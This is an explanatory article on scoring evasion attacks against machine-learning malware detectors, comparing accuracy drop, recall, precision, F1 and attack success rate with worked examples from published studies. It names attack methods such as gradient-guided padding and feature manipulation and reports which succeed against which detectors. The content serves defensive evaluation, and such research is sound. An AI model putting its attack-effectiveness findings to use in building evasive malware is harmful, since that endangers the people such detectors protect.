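# Comparing Attacks on Malware Detectors: Accuracy Drop, Recall, Precision and F1

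## How a malware detector is scored before and after an attack

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. A malware detector examines a file and labels it malicious or benign. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that most commercial antivirus products rely on a database of known signatures. A machine-learning detector can also recognise malware that matches no signature, because it has learned from many examples how malicious files tend to differ from benign ones.

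In an evasion attack, someone alters a malicious file so that the detector classifies it as benign. Researchers have published many of these attacks, and *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compares twelve. Researchers rank attacks by how much each one lowers the detector's accuracy, recall, precision or F1, or by the share of altered files that get through. These measures can rank the same attacks in different orders.

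### From file to verdict

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples against Ensemble Learning-based Windows PE Malware* (To, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps in building a detector: collecting files, extracting features, training a model, and making predictions. Features are numbers that describe a file. Static features come from reading the file without running it, while dynamic features come from running it in an isolated environment and recording what it does.

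*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of more than 3.2 million files, along with trained detectors. Its software turns a Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers that describe its size, how random its bytes look, fields from its header, counts of telltale strings, details of its signing certificate and other properties. The model is a LightGBM classifier, a large collection of small decision trees whose outputs add up to one score. Joyce and colleagues trained it on files that appeared over 52 weeks, then tested it on 606,000 files, half of them malicious, from the following twelve weeks.

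The detector flags a file when the file's score is above the detection threshold, which whoever runs the detector chooses. When Joyce and colleagues allowed the model to flag 1% of the benign files, it caught 94.48% of the malware. A lower threshold would catch at least as much malware but would usually cause more false alarms.

The labels in such a test depend on judgement. Joyce and colleagues took them from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They excluded files that met neither criterion, so the test set is probably somewhat easier than the mix of files a detector scans in practice.

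The neural network in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) takes 2,381 features as input and outputs one probability for "benign" and one for "malware". The two add up to one, so picking the larger is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. MalConv, a network that several attack studies use as their target, reads up to 2 MB of a file's raw bytes instead of prepared features.

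*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes how a detector labels a file. A feature mapping φ turns a file *z* into a list of numbers *x* = φ(*z*), a function *h* gives *x* a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. An evasion attack changes *z* or *x* but leaves φ, *h* and the threshold alone. Comparing scores before and after the attack makes sense because the detector is the same and only the files differ. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates evasion on these grounds from poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training.

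### Four counts, five measures

Researchers score a detector by running it on files with known labels and counting four outcomes. Malware is the positive class throughout, so a "positive" is a file that the detector flags. The table gives the counts for an invented detector tested on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files. All later worked examples use this detector.

| | Detector flags the file | Detector passes the file |
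|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | True positive (TP): 950 | False negative (FN): 50 |
| Benign file | False positive (FP): 50 | True negative (TN): 950 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all files with the right verdict | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 1,900 / 2,000 = 0.95 |
| Recall | Share of malware that the detector catches | TP / (TP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 |
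| Precision | Share of flagged files that are malware | TP / (TP + FP) | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,900 / 2,000 = 0.95 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign files that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |

Malware papers often call recall the "detection rate" or "true positive rate". The false negative rate, the share of malware that the detector misses, is one minus recall.

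F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the inverse of the average of their inverses. The inverse of precision is (TP + FP)/TP and the inverse of recall is (TP + FN)/TP. Their average is (2TP + FP + FN)/2TP, and inverting that gives the formula in the table. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For example, a detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of about 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. The formula doesn't include true negatives, so F1 doesn't reflect how many benign files the detector correctly leaves alone.

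The example detector is designed to score 0.95 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, so that any difference between them after an attack comes from the attack. Precision, recall and F1 are equal because the detector makes as many false positives as false negatives, and accuracy matches them because the two classes are also the same size. The detector is not meant to be realistic. It flags 5% of benign files, or 50,000 in every million, whereas Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

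Now suppose an attacker alters all 1,000 malicious files and leaves the benign files unchanged. Of the 950 malicious files that the detector used to catch, it now misses 200, and it still misses the other 50. The counts become TP 750, FN 250, FP 50 and TN 950. All four measures were 0.95 before the attack. Accuracy falls to 0.85, recall to 0.75 and F1 to about 0.83. Precision falls only to about 0.94, because nearly everything that the detector still flags is malware. The same 200 files lower each measure by a different amount, so a drop in one measure can't be compared directly with a drop in another.

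The benign counts did not change here because the attacker altered only malware, but some studies alter both kinds of file. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply the same technique to every program in the test set and measure evasiveness by the changes in both the false positive and false negative rates. Their attacker wants recall to fall and the false positive rate to rise. This goal differs from getting one malicious file past a scanner and is closer to a possibility Podschwadt and Takabi mention in passing, in which an attacker floods a detector with false alarms until its users stop trusting it.

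### Changing the numbers or changing the file

A feature-space attack edits the list of numbers *x* directly, while a problem-space attack edits the real file *z*, which must still run and do its harm afterwards. The distinction matters for measurement because a successful feature-space attack may not correspond to any working program.

Pierazzi and colleagues trace the difficulty to the feature mapping, which turns files into numbers. For software, there is generally no way to run it backwards from a desired list of numbers to a file. Suppose an attacker wants to add one feature to a program, such as a call to a system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the program may need to import other components, all of which can change further features. These side-effect features, as Pierazzi and colleagues call them, can push the score in either direction, and the attacker generally cannot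 work out their effect in advance. The altered file must also meet four kinds of constraint: the attacker must be able to make the change automatically, the program must still behave as it did, the file must look plausible to a human analyst, and the change must withstand simple clean-up such as the removal of unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on a file can exist only if a feature-space attack on it exists under the constraints that real files impose on the features. A feature-space attack can exist without a corresponding problem-space attack. The theorem does not guarantee that a success rate measured in feature space is an upper limit for real files, because it concerns only whether an attack exists, and a particular attack method may fail to find one that does. A feature-space test that ignores the constraints also provides little information about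 real files.

*Q-MALDetect* (2026), a study of an image-based detector, reports feature-space attacks and attacks on executables separately. Its strongest feature-space attack succeeded 78.7% of the time. Its two attacks on executables succeeded 32.9% and 29.8% of the time, counting a success only if the rebuilt file parsed correctly and the detector scored it as benign. Because the attack methods differ, the gap does not show exactly how much the more realistic setting lowers the success rate, but a reader who saw only the 78.7% figure would misjudge the danger.

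### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. NIST uses three categories. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including the model's architecture and training data. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker can only submit files and see the detector's output. Some detectors output a score, while others give only a verdict, which makes a black-box attack harder. To and colleagues study the harder case, in which the attacker learns only whether an altered file got past the detector.

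An attacker who lacks full knowledge of a detector can train a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge, and try the resulting files on the real target. Podschwadt and Takabi say they tested only white-box attacks because altered inputs that fool one model often fool another. The evidence from real programs is less favourable to the attacker. Salman and colleagues altered programs to evade one detector and found them generally less effective against others.

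How much an attacker knows about the detector tends to vary with the type of attack. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* states that attacks on real files are almost always black-box, because the usual white-box methods need to trace the score back through the feature mapping, which they cannot do. Detectors that read raw bytes are a partial exception, as the padding results below show. If a white-box attack beats a black-box one, the reason may be the extra information rather than a better method.

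### The attacks

A few attacks come up repeatedly below. Most of them use the gradient, which shows how the model's output changes in response to a small change in each input.

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step along the gradient and shifts all the features at once.
- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) takes many small steps and after each one returns to within the permitted amount of change.
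- **JSMA** (an attack based on Jacobian saliency maps) changes the most influential feature, recalculates, and repeats.
- **Random padding** adds random bytes to the end of a file, and **benign padding** adds bytes copied from harmless files.

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, use random and benign padding as baselines. Random padding tests whether extra length alone can mislead the detector, and benign padding tests whether harmless-looking content can outweigh the malicious part. They attacked three versions of MalConv using 400 malicious files that the detector had caught before the attack. Random padding never worked, even with 10,000 added bytes. On the version with the most training data, benign padding evaded detection for 1% of files, and padding chosen with a one-step gradient method did so for 71%. *Adversarial Malware Binaries*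 (2018) also reports that evasion depended on which bytes were added, not just how many. In its test on 200 files, random bytes had little effect, while 10,000 bytes chosen with the gradient achieved 60% evasion.

But against the version of MalConv that Suciu and colleagues trained on a small dataset, benign padding worked better than the gradient method. With 10,000 bytes, benign padding evaded detection 9% of the time, and the gradient method did so 1% of the time.

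The ranking of FGSM and PGD is also unstable. *Q-MALDetect* reports a higher success rate for PGD (52.3%) than for FGSM (42.3%). This is the expected order, because FGSM is designed for speed rather than the best possible result, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and earlier work had found that many small steps, as in PGD, did better than one. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), FGSM did better at every attack budget (the limit on how much the attacker may change), with a best result of 52.89% against 45.19% for PGD. The attacks there targeted a substitute neural network and then had to carry over to a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees. Perhaps the many small steps fitted PGD's changes too closely to the substitute. PGD's changes were also 21.4% smaller on average, which might count in its favour for somebody who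 cares about small changes.

The same attack on the same detector can look strong or weak depending on the metric. In one of Podschwadt and Takabi's tests on Android apps, an attack that adds features typical of benign apps lowered accuracy only from 0.99 to 0.98. In the same test, the share of malware missed rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the evasion rate was 0.32. Accuracy fell so little because only about 5,500 of the more than 120,000 apps in the dataset are malware, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would have concluded that the attack hardly worked. Calling one attack on a detector stronger than another is therefore ambiguous unless the metric is specified.

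## Accuracy drop and why it is so widely used

Accuracy under attack is the share of files that a detector still labels correctly after an attacker has altered some of them. Some papers call it robust accuracy. The accuracy drop is the gap between this figure and the accuracy on the original, or clean, test set. If A is the clean accuracy and A′ is the accuracy under attack, then:

- absolute accuracy drop = A − A′, in percentage points
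- relative accuracy drop = (A − A′) / A, as a percentage of the clean accuracy

The attack on the example detector lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85, an absolute drop of 10 points and a relative drop of about 10.5%. The two figures differ more when clean accuracy is lower. The random forest in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* had a clean accuracy of 0.882, and FGSM lowered it to 0.471 at one of the larger attack budgets, an absolute drop of 41.1 points and a relative drop of 46.6%. A reader who mistook the relative figure for percentage points would think accuracy had fallen to about 0.42.

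If several attacks target the same detector on the same test set, the clean accuracy A is the same for all of them, so accuracy under attack, absolute drop and relative drop rank the attacks identically. The three measures can still give different rankings when comparing detectors.

### Where the measure came from

*Impacto de ataques de evasão e eficácia da defesa baseada em treinamento adversário em detectores de malware* (Silva, Fernandes Junior and Zarpelão, 2024) notes that research on evasion attacks against machine learning began largely in computer vision and later spread to malware. The standard image experiment plots accuracy against the size of the permitted change. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, a network that reads handwritten digits classified clean images with 98.63% accuracy. The PGD attack lowered this to 97.58% with a very small permitted change and to 32.47%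 with a larger one.

Accuracy suits that experiment well. None of the ten digits is the "positive" class, and mistaking a 3 for an 8 is no worse than the reverse. The attacker also alters every image in the test set, so accuracy is measured only on altered images. In malware detection, missing a malicious file and flagging a benign one have different consequences, and an attacker who wants to evade the detector alters only the malicious files.

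Accuracy is also convenient. It needs only the detector's verdicts, works for any number of classes, and gives one number per detector, which helps when comparing many detectors. *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) combines nine ways of representing a program with three learning algorithms, which makes 27 detectors of malware for internet-connected devices. It summarises the effect of its attacks as an "accuracy reduction of up to 70%". Accuracy fell most in detectors based on the text strings inside a program, in one case from 98.48% to 29.08%.

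Early surveys described attacks in the same way. In *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security*, Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues (2019) give a fall from 97% to 5% as the greatest effect they found, but do not name the study it came from. *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection* (2019) reports that the padding attack from *Adversarial Malware Binaries* cut "detection accuracy" from 94% to almost 50%. The 60% evasion rate given earlier for that attack is a share of malicious files. Converting one figure into the other requires the mix of malicious and benign files behind the accuracy, which the survey's summary does not give.

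### Whether it is the common yardstick

Papers that design attacks specifically for malware often use attack success rate instead. *PhantomCall* (2026) calls it "the most commonly used metric" for attacks on malware classifiers, and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) makes nearly the same claim. Both measure it as the share of previously detected malware that evades detection after the attack. Each cites only three or four papers in support, so their claims are better evidence of what specialists consider normal than of how often each measure is used.

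Other malware papers use recall in some form. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) uses it as the main measure. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) evaluates defences by success rate, recall on unaltered malware, and the computation required. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) compares detection rates before and after an attack. On one Android detector, its stronger attack lowered the rate from 96.87% to 14.36%, a recall drop of 82.5 percentage points.

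*Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports accuracy, precision and recall, but argues that the loss of accuracy matters less because accuracy also covers benign programs. It focuses on precision instead because it takes precision to show how much malware the detector catches, although recall is the metric that measures this.

Accuracy remains common where researchers run general-purpose attacks over a whole test set, as in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*. The success rate in that study counts every misclassified file, benign or malicious, so it equals one minus the accuracy under attack. The study also combines several measures into a "resilience index" that includes accuracy under attack twice, with 40% of the weight on A′/A and another 40% on one minus the success rate.

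*RoMA* (2025) also reports both measures. It concerns models that attribute malware to its source, a task closer to image recognition because there is no benign class to keep accuracy high. Its two undefended models had accuracy below 2% under attack, and the attack success rate was above 98%.

A paper's wording can also hide which measure it used. Silva and colleagues write in their abstract that strong attacks significantly reduce detector "accuracy", but they measure severity as the relative loss of recall, 1 − R′/R, where R is the recall before the attack and R′ the recall after it. They had good reason to avoid accuracy, because only 4% of their test files were malicious.

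### How the malware share limits the drop

Suppose a test set contains N files, M of them malicious, so that the malware share is π = M/N. If the attacker alters only the malware, TN stays the same and only the number of true positives can change, from TP to TP′:

A − A′ = (TP + TN)/N − (TP′ + TN)/N = (TP − TP′)/N

Multiplying and dividing by M gives:

A − A′ = (M/N) × (TP − TP′)/M = π × (R − R′)

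The drop in accuracy equals the share of files that are malicious multiplied by the drop in recall. For the example detector, half of the files are malicious and recall fell by 20 points, so accuracy fell by 10 points.

Recall cannot fall below zero, so the accuracy drop cannot exceed π × R, which is at most π. If malware makes up 10% of the test set, an attack that gets every malicious file past the detector lowers accuracy by at most 10 points. The example detector, whose recall is 0.95, would lose 9.5 points on such a set. Its accuracy would still be 0.855, although it would detect no malware.

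Accuracy drop can be misleading when most of the test set is benign. Silva and colleagues used a test set of 2,400 benign apps and 100 malicious ones, on which a program that labelled every app benign would have an accuracy of 96%. One of their neural networks had a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.497, so it caught 91 malicious apps and flagged about 92 benign ones, for an accuracy of about 96.0%. One attack reduced its recall to zero, but its accuracy would have fallen only to about 92.3%.

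In the Android test from Podschwadt and Takabi described earlier, the share of malware that the detector missed rose by 14 points. If the test set had the same mix of files as their dataset, the formula gives an accuracy drop of about 0.6 points, which rounding can turn into the one point they report.

It can also help to interpret a figure that comes without details. Ibitoye and colleagues report a fall from 97% to 5%, or 92 points. If the attacker altered only malware and the classifier separated malicious files from benign ones, malware must have made up at least 92% of the test set. If its share was smaller, the attack must have affected benign files too, or the classifier had a different task. The survey lists "malware classification" separately from "malware detection", so the figure may come from a model that sorts malware into families.

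### Checking the formula on EvoAAttack

In *Breaking the Anti-Malware*, Rathore, Praneeth B and colleagues (2023) report enough numbers to test the formula on real detectors. They built thirteen Android malware detectors that use the permissions an app requests. Their attack, EvoAAttack, makes up to five changes to each malicious app, which it searches for by repeated random variation and selection.

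The dataset contains 5,560 malicious and 5,721 benign apps, so π is about 0.493. The thirteen detectors had a mean recall of about 0.928 before the attack. EvoAAttack then got 97.48% of the malware that they had caught past them, on average. The calculation is:

- recall drop ≈ 0.928 × 0.9748 ≈ 0.904
- accuracy drop ≈ 0.493 × 0.904 ≈ 0.446, or 44.6 points

Rathore and colleagues report that mean accuracy fell from 94.87% to 50.31%, a drop of 44.56 points. The calculation comes close to this, although it multiplies averages and uses the malware share of the whole dataset, which may differ slightly from the test set's.

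An accuracy of 50.31% is close to what random guessing would achieve, but the detectors caught only about 2% of the malware, while guessing would have caught half. Nearly all their remaining accuracy came from benign apps, which the attacker had not modified.

The same paper shows how accuracy drop and accuracy under attack can give different impressions of a defence. Rathore and colleagues retrained the detectors on a compressed version of the features and attacked them again:

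| Detectors | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.87% | 50.31% | 44.56 points |
| With the defence | 92.31% | 65.65% | 26.66 points |

The defence raised accuracy under attack by 15.34 points, while the accuracy drop shrank by 17.90. The 2.56-point difference is the clean accuracy lost to the defence. If the accuracy drop is the only measure, lowering clean accuracy makes a defence look better, because there is then less accuracy to lose under attack.

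### Three test sets that give three accuracies

The formula assumes altered malware replaces the original malware and the benign files stay in the test set. Some studies test only on malware, and others add altered copies while keeping the originals. Studies of all three kinds may call the result "accuracy".

The example detector catches 950 of the 1,000 original malicious files and 750 of the 1,000 versions altered by the attack. It correctly passes 950 of the 1,000 benign files.

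| Test set under attack | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered malware only | 750 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 20 points |
| Altered malware and benign files | 1,700 of 2,000 | 0.85 | 10 points |
| Original malware, altered malware and benign files | 2,650 of 3,000 | 0.883 | 6.7 points |

The attack and the detector are the same in every row, yet the largest drop is three times the smallest.

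On a malware-only test set, accuracy is the same as recall, because every correct verdict is a true positive. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reports this kind of accuracy, measured only on altered malware after retraining the detector. It warns that the result can overstate robustness, because the test files come from the same attack strategy as the retraining files. Ibitoye and colleagues describe a network security case in which an attack cut "detection accuracy" for one kind of traffic flood from 100% to 0%. This figure also makes sense as recall, since it refers to catching the flood and not to handling ordinary traffic.

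In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrain a random forest against an attacker that learns which changes help a file evade detection. They keep the original malware and add altered copies. Before any retraining, the attacker had an evasion rate of 95.83% on the Mokes malware family, but accuracy fell only from 1.00 to 0.68, and recall from 1.00 to 0.51.

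These figures fit a test set of 48 malicious and 52 benign files, with 46 of the malicious files producing successful copies. The researchers seem to have added only those 46 copies. The detector would then be right on 100 of 146 files, an accuracy of 0.68, and would catch 48 of 94 malicious files, a recall of 0.51. Adding all 48 copies would give an accuracy of 0.69 and a recall of 0.52. The same reconstruction reproduces the baseline results for the study's other two malware families.

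On this reading, the same attack would have given an accuracy of 0.54 if the altered malware had replaced the originals, and 0.04 on altered malware alone. Almost all of the recall of 0.51 comes from the originals, which the detector still recognised perfectly. It caught almost none of the altered malware, but the recall is especially easy to misread as meaning that it caught half.

Adding copies also raises the malware share, so accuracy can change even if the attack achieves nothing. Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 malicious files and passes all 1,000 benign ones, for an accuracy of 0.90. Adding a copy of every malicious file, with all the verdicts unchanged, lowers accuracy to 2,600/3,000, or about 0.87, a drop of about 3 points that has nothing to do with evasion.

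### When accuracy drop ranks attacks correctly

The best argument for accuracy drop is that it ranks attacks in the same order as recall drop, including ties, if every attack faces the same detector on the same test set and alters only malware. Accuracy drop is then recall drop multiplied by π, the malware share of the test set, which is the same positive number for every attack. A reader who knows π can recover the recall drop by dividing the accuracy drop by it. Under these conditions, it would be a mistake to criticise a ranking for using accuracy instead of recall. A later section proves when precision and F1 must agree as well.

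When 4% of the files are malware, one point of accuracy corresponds to 25 points of recall. A paper that rounds accuracy to the nearest per cent could therefore report the same accuracy drop for two attacks even though one gets many more malicious files past the detector.

The size of the drop is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on the share of malicious files in the test set. A 10-point drop means that recall fell by 20 points if half of the test files are malicious, but by 100 points if only a tenth are. *Q-MALDetect* warns that comparisons with earlier attacks must account for differences in models, budgets and denominators, among other things. The share of malicious files matters just as much when comparing accuracy drops.

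The ranking becomes unreliable when benign files change too. Abusnaina and colleagues packed both malicious and benign programs, compressing them so that their contents are hidden until they run. Their neural network that looks at text strings still caught 100% of the packed malware, but it also flagged every packed benign program as malware. Given the mix of files in their dataset, its overall accuracy would have fallen from about 98% to about 57%, even though no malware evaded it.

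One of their padding results is even easier to misread. In a table of attacks that use full knowledge of the detector, they list an accuracy of 63.73% for a neural network that treats each program as an image. A separate table that splits the results by class gives the same figure for padded benign programs alone. The network caught every padded malicious program, so weighting both classes by their share of the dataset would give an accuracy of about 84%.

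## Attack success rate and the files it is counted over

Attack success rate is the share of attacked malware that gets past the detector. It excludes benign files, so having many of them in the test set doesn't dilute it the way it dilutes an accuracy drop. But researchers disagree about which malicious files to count, and the same attack can score 8% or 25% depending on the choice.

### Three ways to count

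The simplest version divides by all the malware in the test. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) measures evasion of its classifier in this way, and so does *Learning to Look Benign*. If FN′ is the number of malicious files that pass after the attack, then:

- all-malware rate = FN′ / (TP + FN)

This rate credits the attack with files that the detector missed anyway. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, which presents an attack called MalGuise, and *PhantomCall* count only malware that the detector caught before the attack. Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, do the same but call the result an evasion rate. If E is the number of files that the detector caught before the attack and misses after it, then:

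- ASR = E / TP

From here on, "ASR" means this version. A stricter count also asks whether the altered file still works as malware. Let W be the number of previously caught files that still work after the alteration, and let V be the number of those that evade:

- working-file rate = V / W

To compare the rates, take the earlier attack on the example detector. Suppose that someone then runs all 1,000 altered files and finds the following:

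| Altered files | Number | Still work |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before, missed now | 200 | 80 |
| Caught before and now | 750 | 720 |
| Missed before and now | 50 | 40 |

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-malware rate | 250 / 1,000 | 25.0% |
| ASR | 200 / 950 | 21.1% |
| Working files that pass, over all malware | 120 / 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Working-file rate | 80 / 800 | 10.0% |
| Working files that newly pass, over malware caught before | 80 / 950 | 8.4% |

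The 12.0% follows the definition in *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* (Hu, Ebrahimi and Chen, 2021), which divides the number of files that both evade the detector and still work by the number of malware files given to the attack. This excludes broken files but still counts files the detector missed before the attack. The paper's own attack scored 24.51%, and the weakest attack in its comparison scored 1.27%. Files the detector already missed would probably have evaded it under the weakest attack too, so they can't explain much of the 24.51%.

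The working-file rate leaves broken files out of both the numerator and the denominator, so an attack can score higher by breaking more files. If only 120 of the 750 files still caught had worked, the rate would be 80/200, or 40%. That is four times as high, even though the attacker would have the same 80 usable files and would have broken many more. Dividing by all the malware caught before the attack avoids this problem.

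Such exclusions can be large. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) excluded non-functional files from its evaluation and reports that they made up more than 90% of the original dataset. The paper is unclear about whether the attack broke those files or they never ran. Excluding them is reasonable if they never ran, but if the attack broke them, they are failures and belong in the denominator.

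Leaving out files that the attack could not improve raises the rate even more directly. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports a success rate of 69.88% over all attempts, and up to 97% without those files. Only the 69.88% describes the attack's chance of success on a new file, because the 97% excludes files where the attack could not make progress.

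### From success rate to recall

If the attacker alters only malware that the detector catches, ASR and recall carry the same information. The attack removes E = TP × ASR files from the true positives, which leaves:

TP′ = TP × (1 − ASR)

Dividing both sides by the total amount of malware, which the attack does not change, gives:

R′ = R × (1 − ASR)

For the example detector, recall after the attack is 0.95 × (1 − 200/950) = 0.75, as before. The result is the same if the attacker also alters the files the detector missed before the attack, as long as the detector still misses them.

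Rearranging gives ASR = 1 − R′/R, which is the relative loss of recall. Silva and colleagues' measure of severity is therefore an attack success rate. A reader can also use the formula to calculate ASR when a paper reports only recall. For example, recall for the Android detector in *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* fell from 96.87% to 14.36%, which gives an ASR of about 85%.

The all-malware rate is 1 − R′, or (1 − R) + R × ASR. It exceeds ASR by (1 − R) × (1 − ASR). This gap is small if the detector caught nearly all malware before the attack or if the attack nearly always works. It is largest when the attack rarely works and the detector already misses a lot of malware. Jurečková and colleagues divide by all the files submitted to the classifier, but their detector had a clean recall of 1.00 on the Mokes family, so dividing by only the detected files would give the same 95.83% they report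 there.

### Misses that existed before the attack

In an early example, Podschwadt and Takabi attacked two neural networks. One was trained on Drebin, the large Android dataset described earlier, reduced to 500 features per app. The other was trained on APDS, a set of 398 apps, half of them malicious, described by the permissions they request. The Drebin network missed 5.6% of unaltered malware and the APDS network missed 11.7%, rates that Podschwadt and Takabi call natural evasion. The table gives the evasion rates they report for all twelve attacks and each rate's difference from natural evasion in percentage points.

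| Attack | Drebin: evasion | Drebin: added | APDS: evasion | APDS: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural evasion) | 5.6% | – | 11.7% | – |
| Repeated FGSM, fixed rounding | 15.0% | 9.4 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Repeated FGSM, random rounding | 15.0% | 9.4 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Bit gradient ascent | 5.6% | 0.0 | 11.7% | 0.0 |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 12.7% | 7.1 | 13.7% | 2.0 |
| JSMA | 32.8% | 27.2 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
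| Adding benign-looking features | 32.8% | 27.2 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| The same, chosen at random | 6.0% | 0.4 | 11.7% | 0.0 |
| Removing malicious-looking features | 25.4% | 19.8 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| The same, chosen at random | 24.7% | 19.1 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Alternately adding and removing | 27.0% | 21.4 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| The same, chosen at random | 18.1% | 12.5 | 96.1% | 84.4 |
| MalGAN (a generative network) | 0.0% | −5.6 | 77.1% | 65.4 |

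Bit gradient ascent has an evasion rate of 11.7% on APDS, the same as unaltered malware, so the attack did not increase evasion. The same is true of adding features at random. Bit coordinate ascent on Drebin has a similar rate, 12.7%, but it raised evasion by 7.1 points. Without the rates for unaltered malware, bit gradient ascent on APDS and bit coordinate ascent on Drebin would look almost equally effective.

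Small test sets make such margins even less reliable. Podschwadt and Takabi tested on a quarter of their data, which for APDS means about 50 malicious apps, so the 2.0-point gain from bit coordinate ascent there amounts to a single app.

Subtracting the natural rate from the rate under attack gives the percentage points that the attack added. ASR divides this difference by the share of files the detector caught before the attack, because only those files could become new misses. If n is the natural rate, e is the rate under attack, and missed files stay missed, then ASR = (e − n) / (1 − n). For JSMA on Drebin, this is 27.2 / 94.4, or 28.8%. The correction does not change the order of attacks on the same detector and files, since n is the same for all of them, but it does change how effective they look and can change comparisons across datasets.

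The table also helps explain why adding benign-looking features raised the share of malware missed only to 0.19 in the Drebin test from the first section. That figure is the midpoint between the 5.6% missed without an attack and the 32.8% missed under attack. The miss rates for the other attacks on Drebin are also midpoints, to within rounding, so the researchers seem to have calculated them on original and altered malware together. Using 0.19 as the miss rate in the recall formula would give an ASR of about 14%, half the correct figure.

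Altering a file can make a detector catch it when it had missed the original. On Drebin, the detector caught every file that MalGAN altered, including those it had missed in their original form. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports the same effect on a larger scale. Its final set holds 44,347 altered malicious programs, tested against EMBER, a decision-tree detector for Windows files. EMBER missed 92.5% of them, but it had already missed 57.9% of the originals. Of the programs it had originally caught, 98.4% evaded it after alteration.

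Here the all-malware rate is lower than ASR, which is possible only because EMBER detected 3,001 altered programs that it had missed in their original form. The recall formula gives a recall of about 0.7% after the attack, but the actual figure is about 7.5%, and those 3,001 programs account for the difference. An attacker who knows which files already pass could leave them unaltered, so ASR is the better guide to what the attack can do for such an attacker.

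### Whether the altered file still works

An altered file that crashes or no longer does any harm is useless to an attacker, even if every detector passes it. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and *PhantomCall* therefore report a semantics preservation rate (SPR) alongside ASR:

- SPR = evading files that still behave as before / all evading files

Multiplying ASR by SPR gives the share of previously caught malware that evades detection and still works. In the worked example, 21.1% × 40% gives the 8.4% in the table.

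*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* checks altered programs by running them and the originals in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and comparing the lists of system functions they call. The distance between two lists is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so the researchers also ran each original twice and measured the distance between its two runs. An altered program passes if its distance from the original is below the 99.5th percentile of those distances.

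Checking whether evading files still work can change which attack looks stronger. Against the detector Magic, set to flag 0.1% of benign files, the attack SRL had an ASR of 86.77% and the attack MMO had an ASR of 40.13%. But SRL is a feature-space attack and produces no runnable files. MMO produces real files, and 39.8% of the evading ones kept their behaviour (its SPR), so about 16% of the malware both evaded Magic and still worked. MalGuise had an ASR of 99.42% and an SPR of 92.28%, or about 92% combined. The combined figures are estimates because the researchers checked only a random tenth of the evading files.

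*PhantomCall* follows the same procedure on 211 to 300 evading files for each combination of detector and threshold, and reports an SPR between 86% and 97%. Every attacked file evaded MalConv at its stricter setting for false alarms, but only 86.26% of those checked kept their behaviour. Of the 1,706 files checked in all, 147 failed, 64 because they behaved too differently and 83 because they made fewer than 20 system calls.

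Both figures are probably somewhat too high. The limit comes from nearly the most erratic programs in the sample, so a program that normally behaves consistently could change noticeably and still pass. *PhantomCall* also checked only malware whose original made at least 20 calls in both runs. This avoids unreliable comparisons between very short lists, but the SPR therefore does not cover malware that does little in a sandbox.

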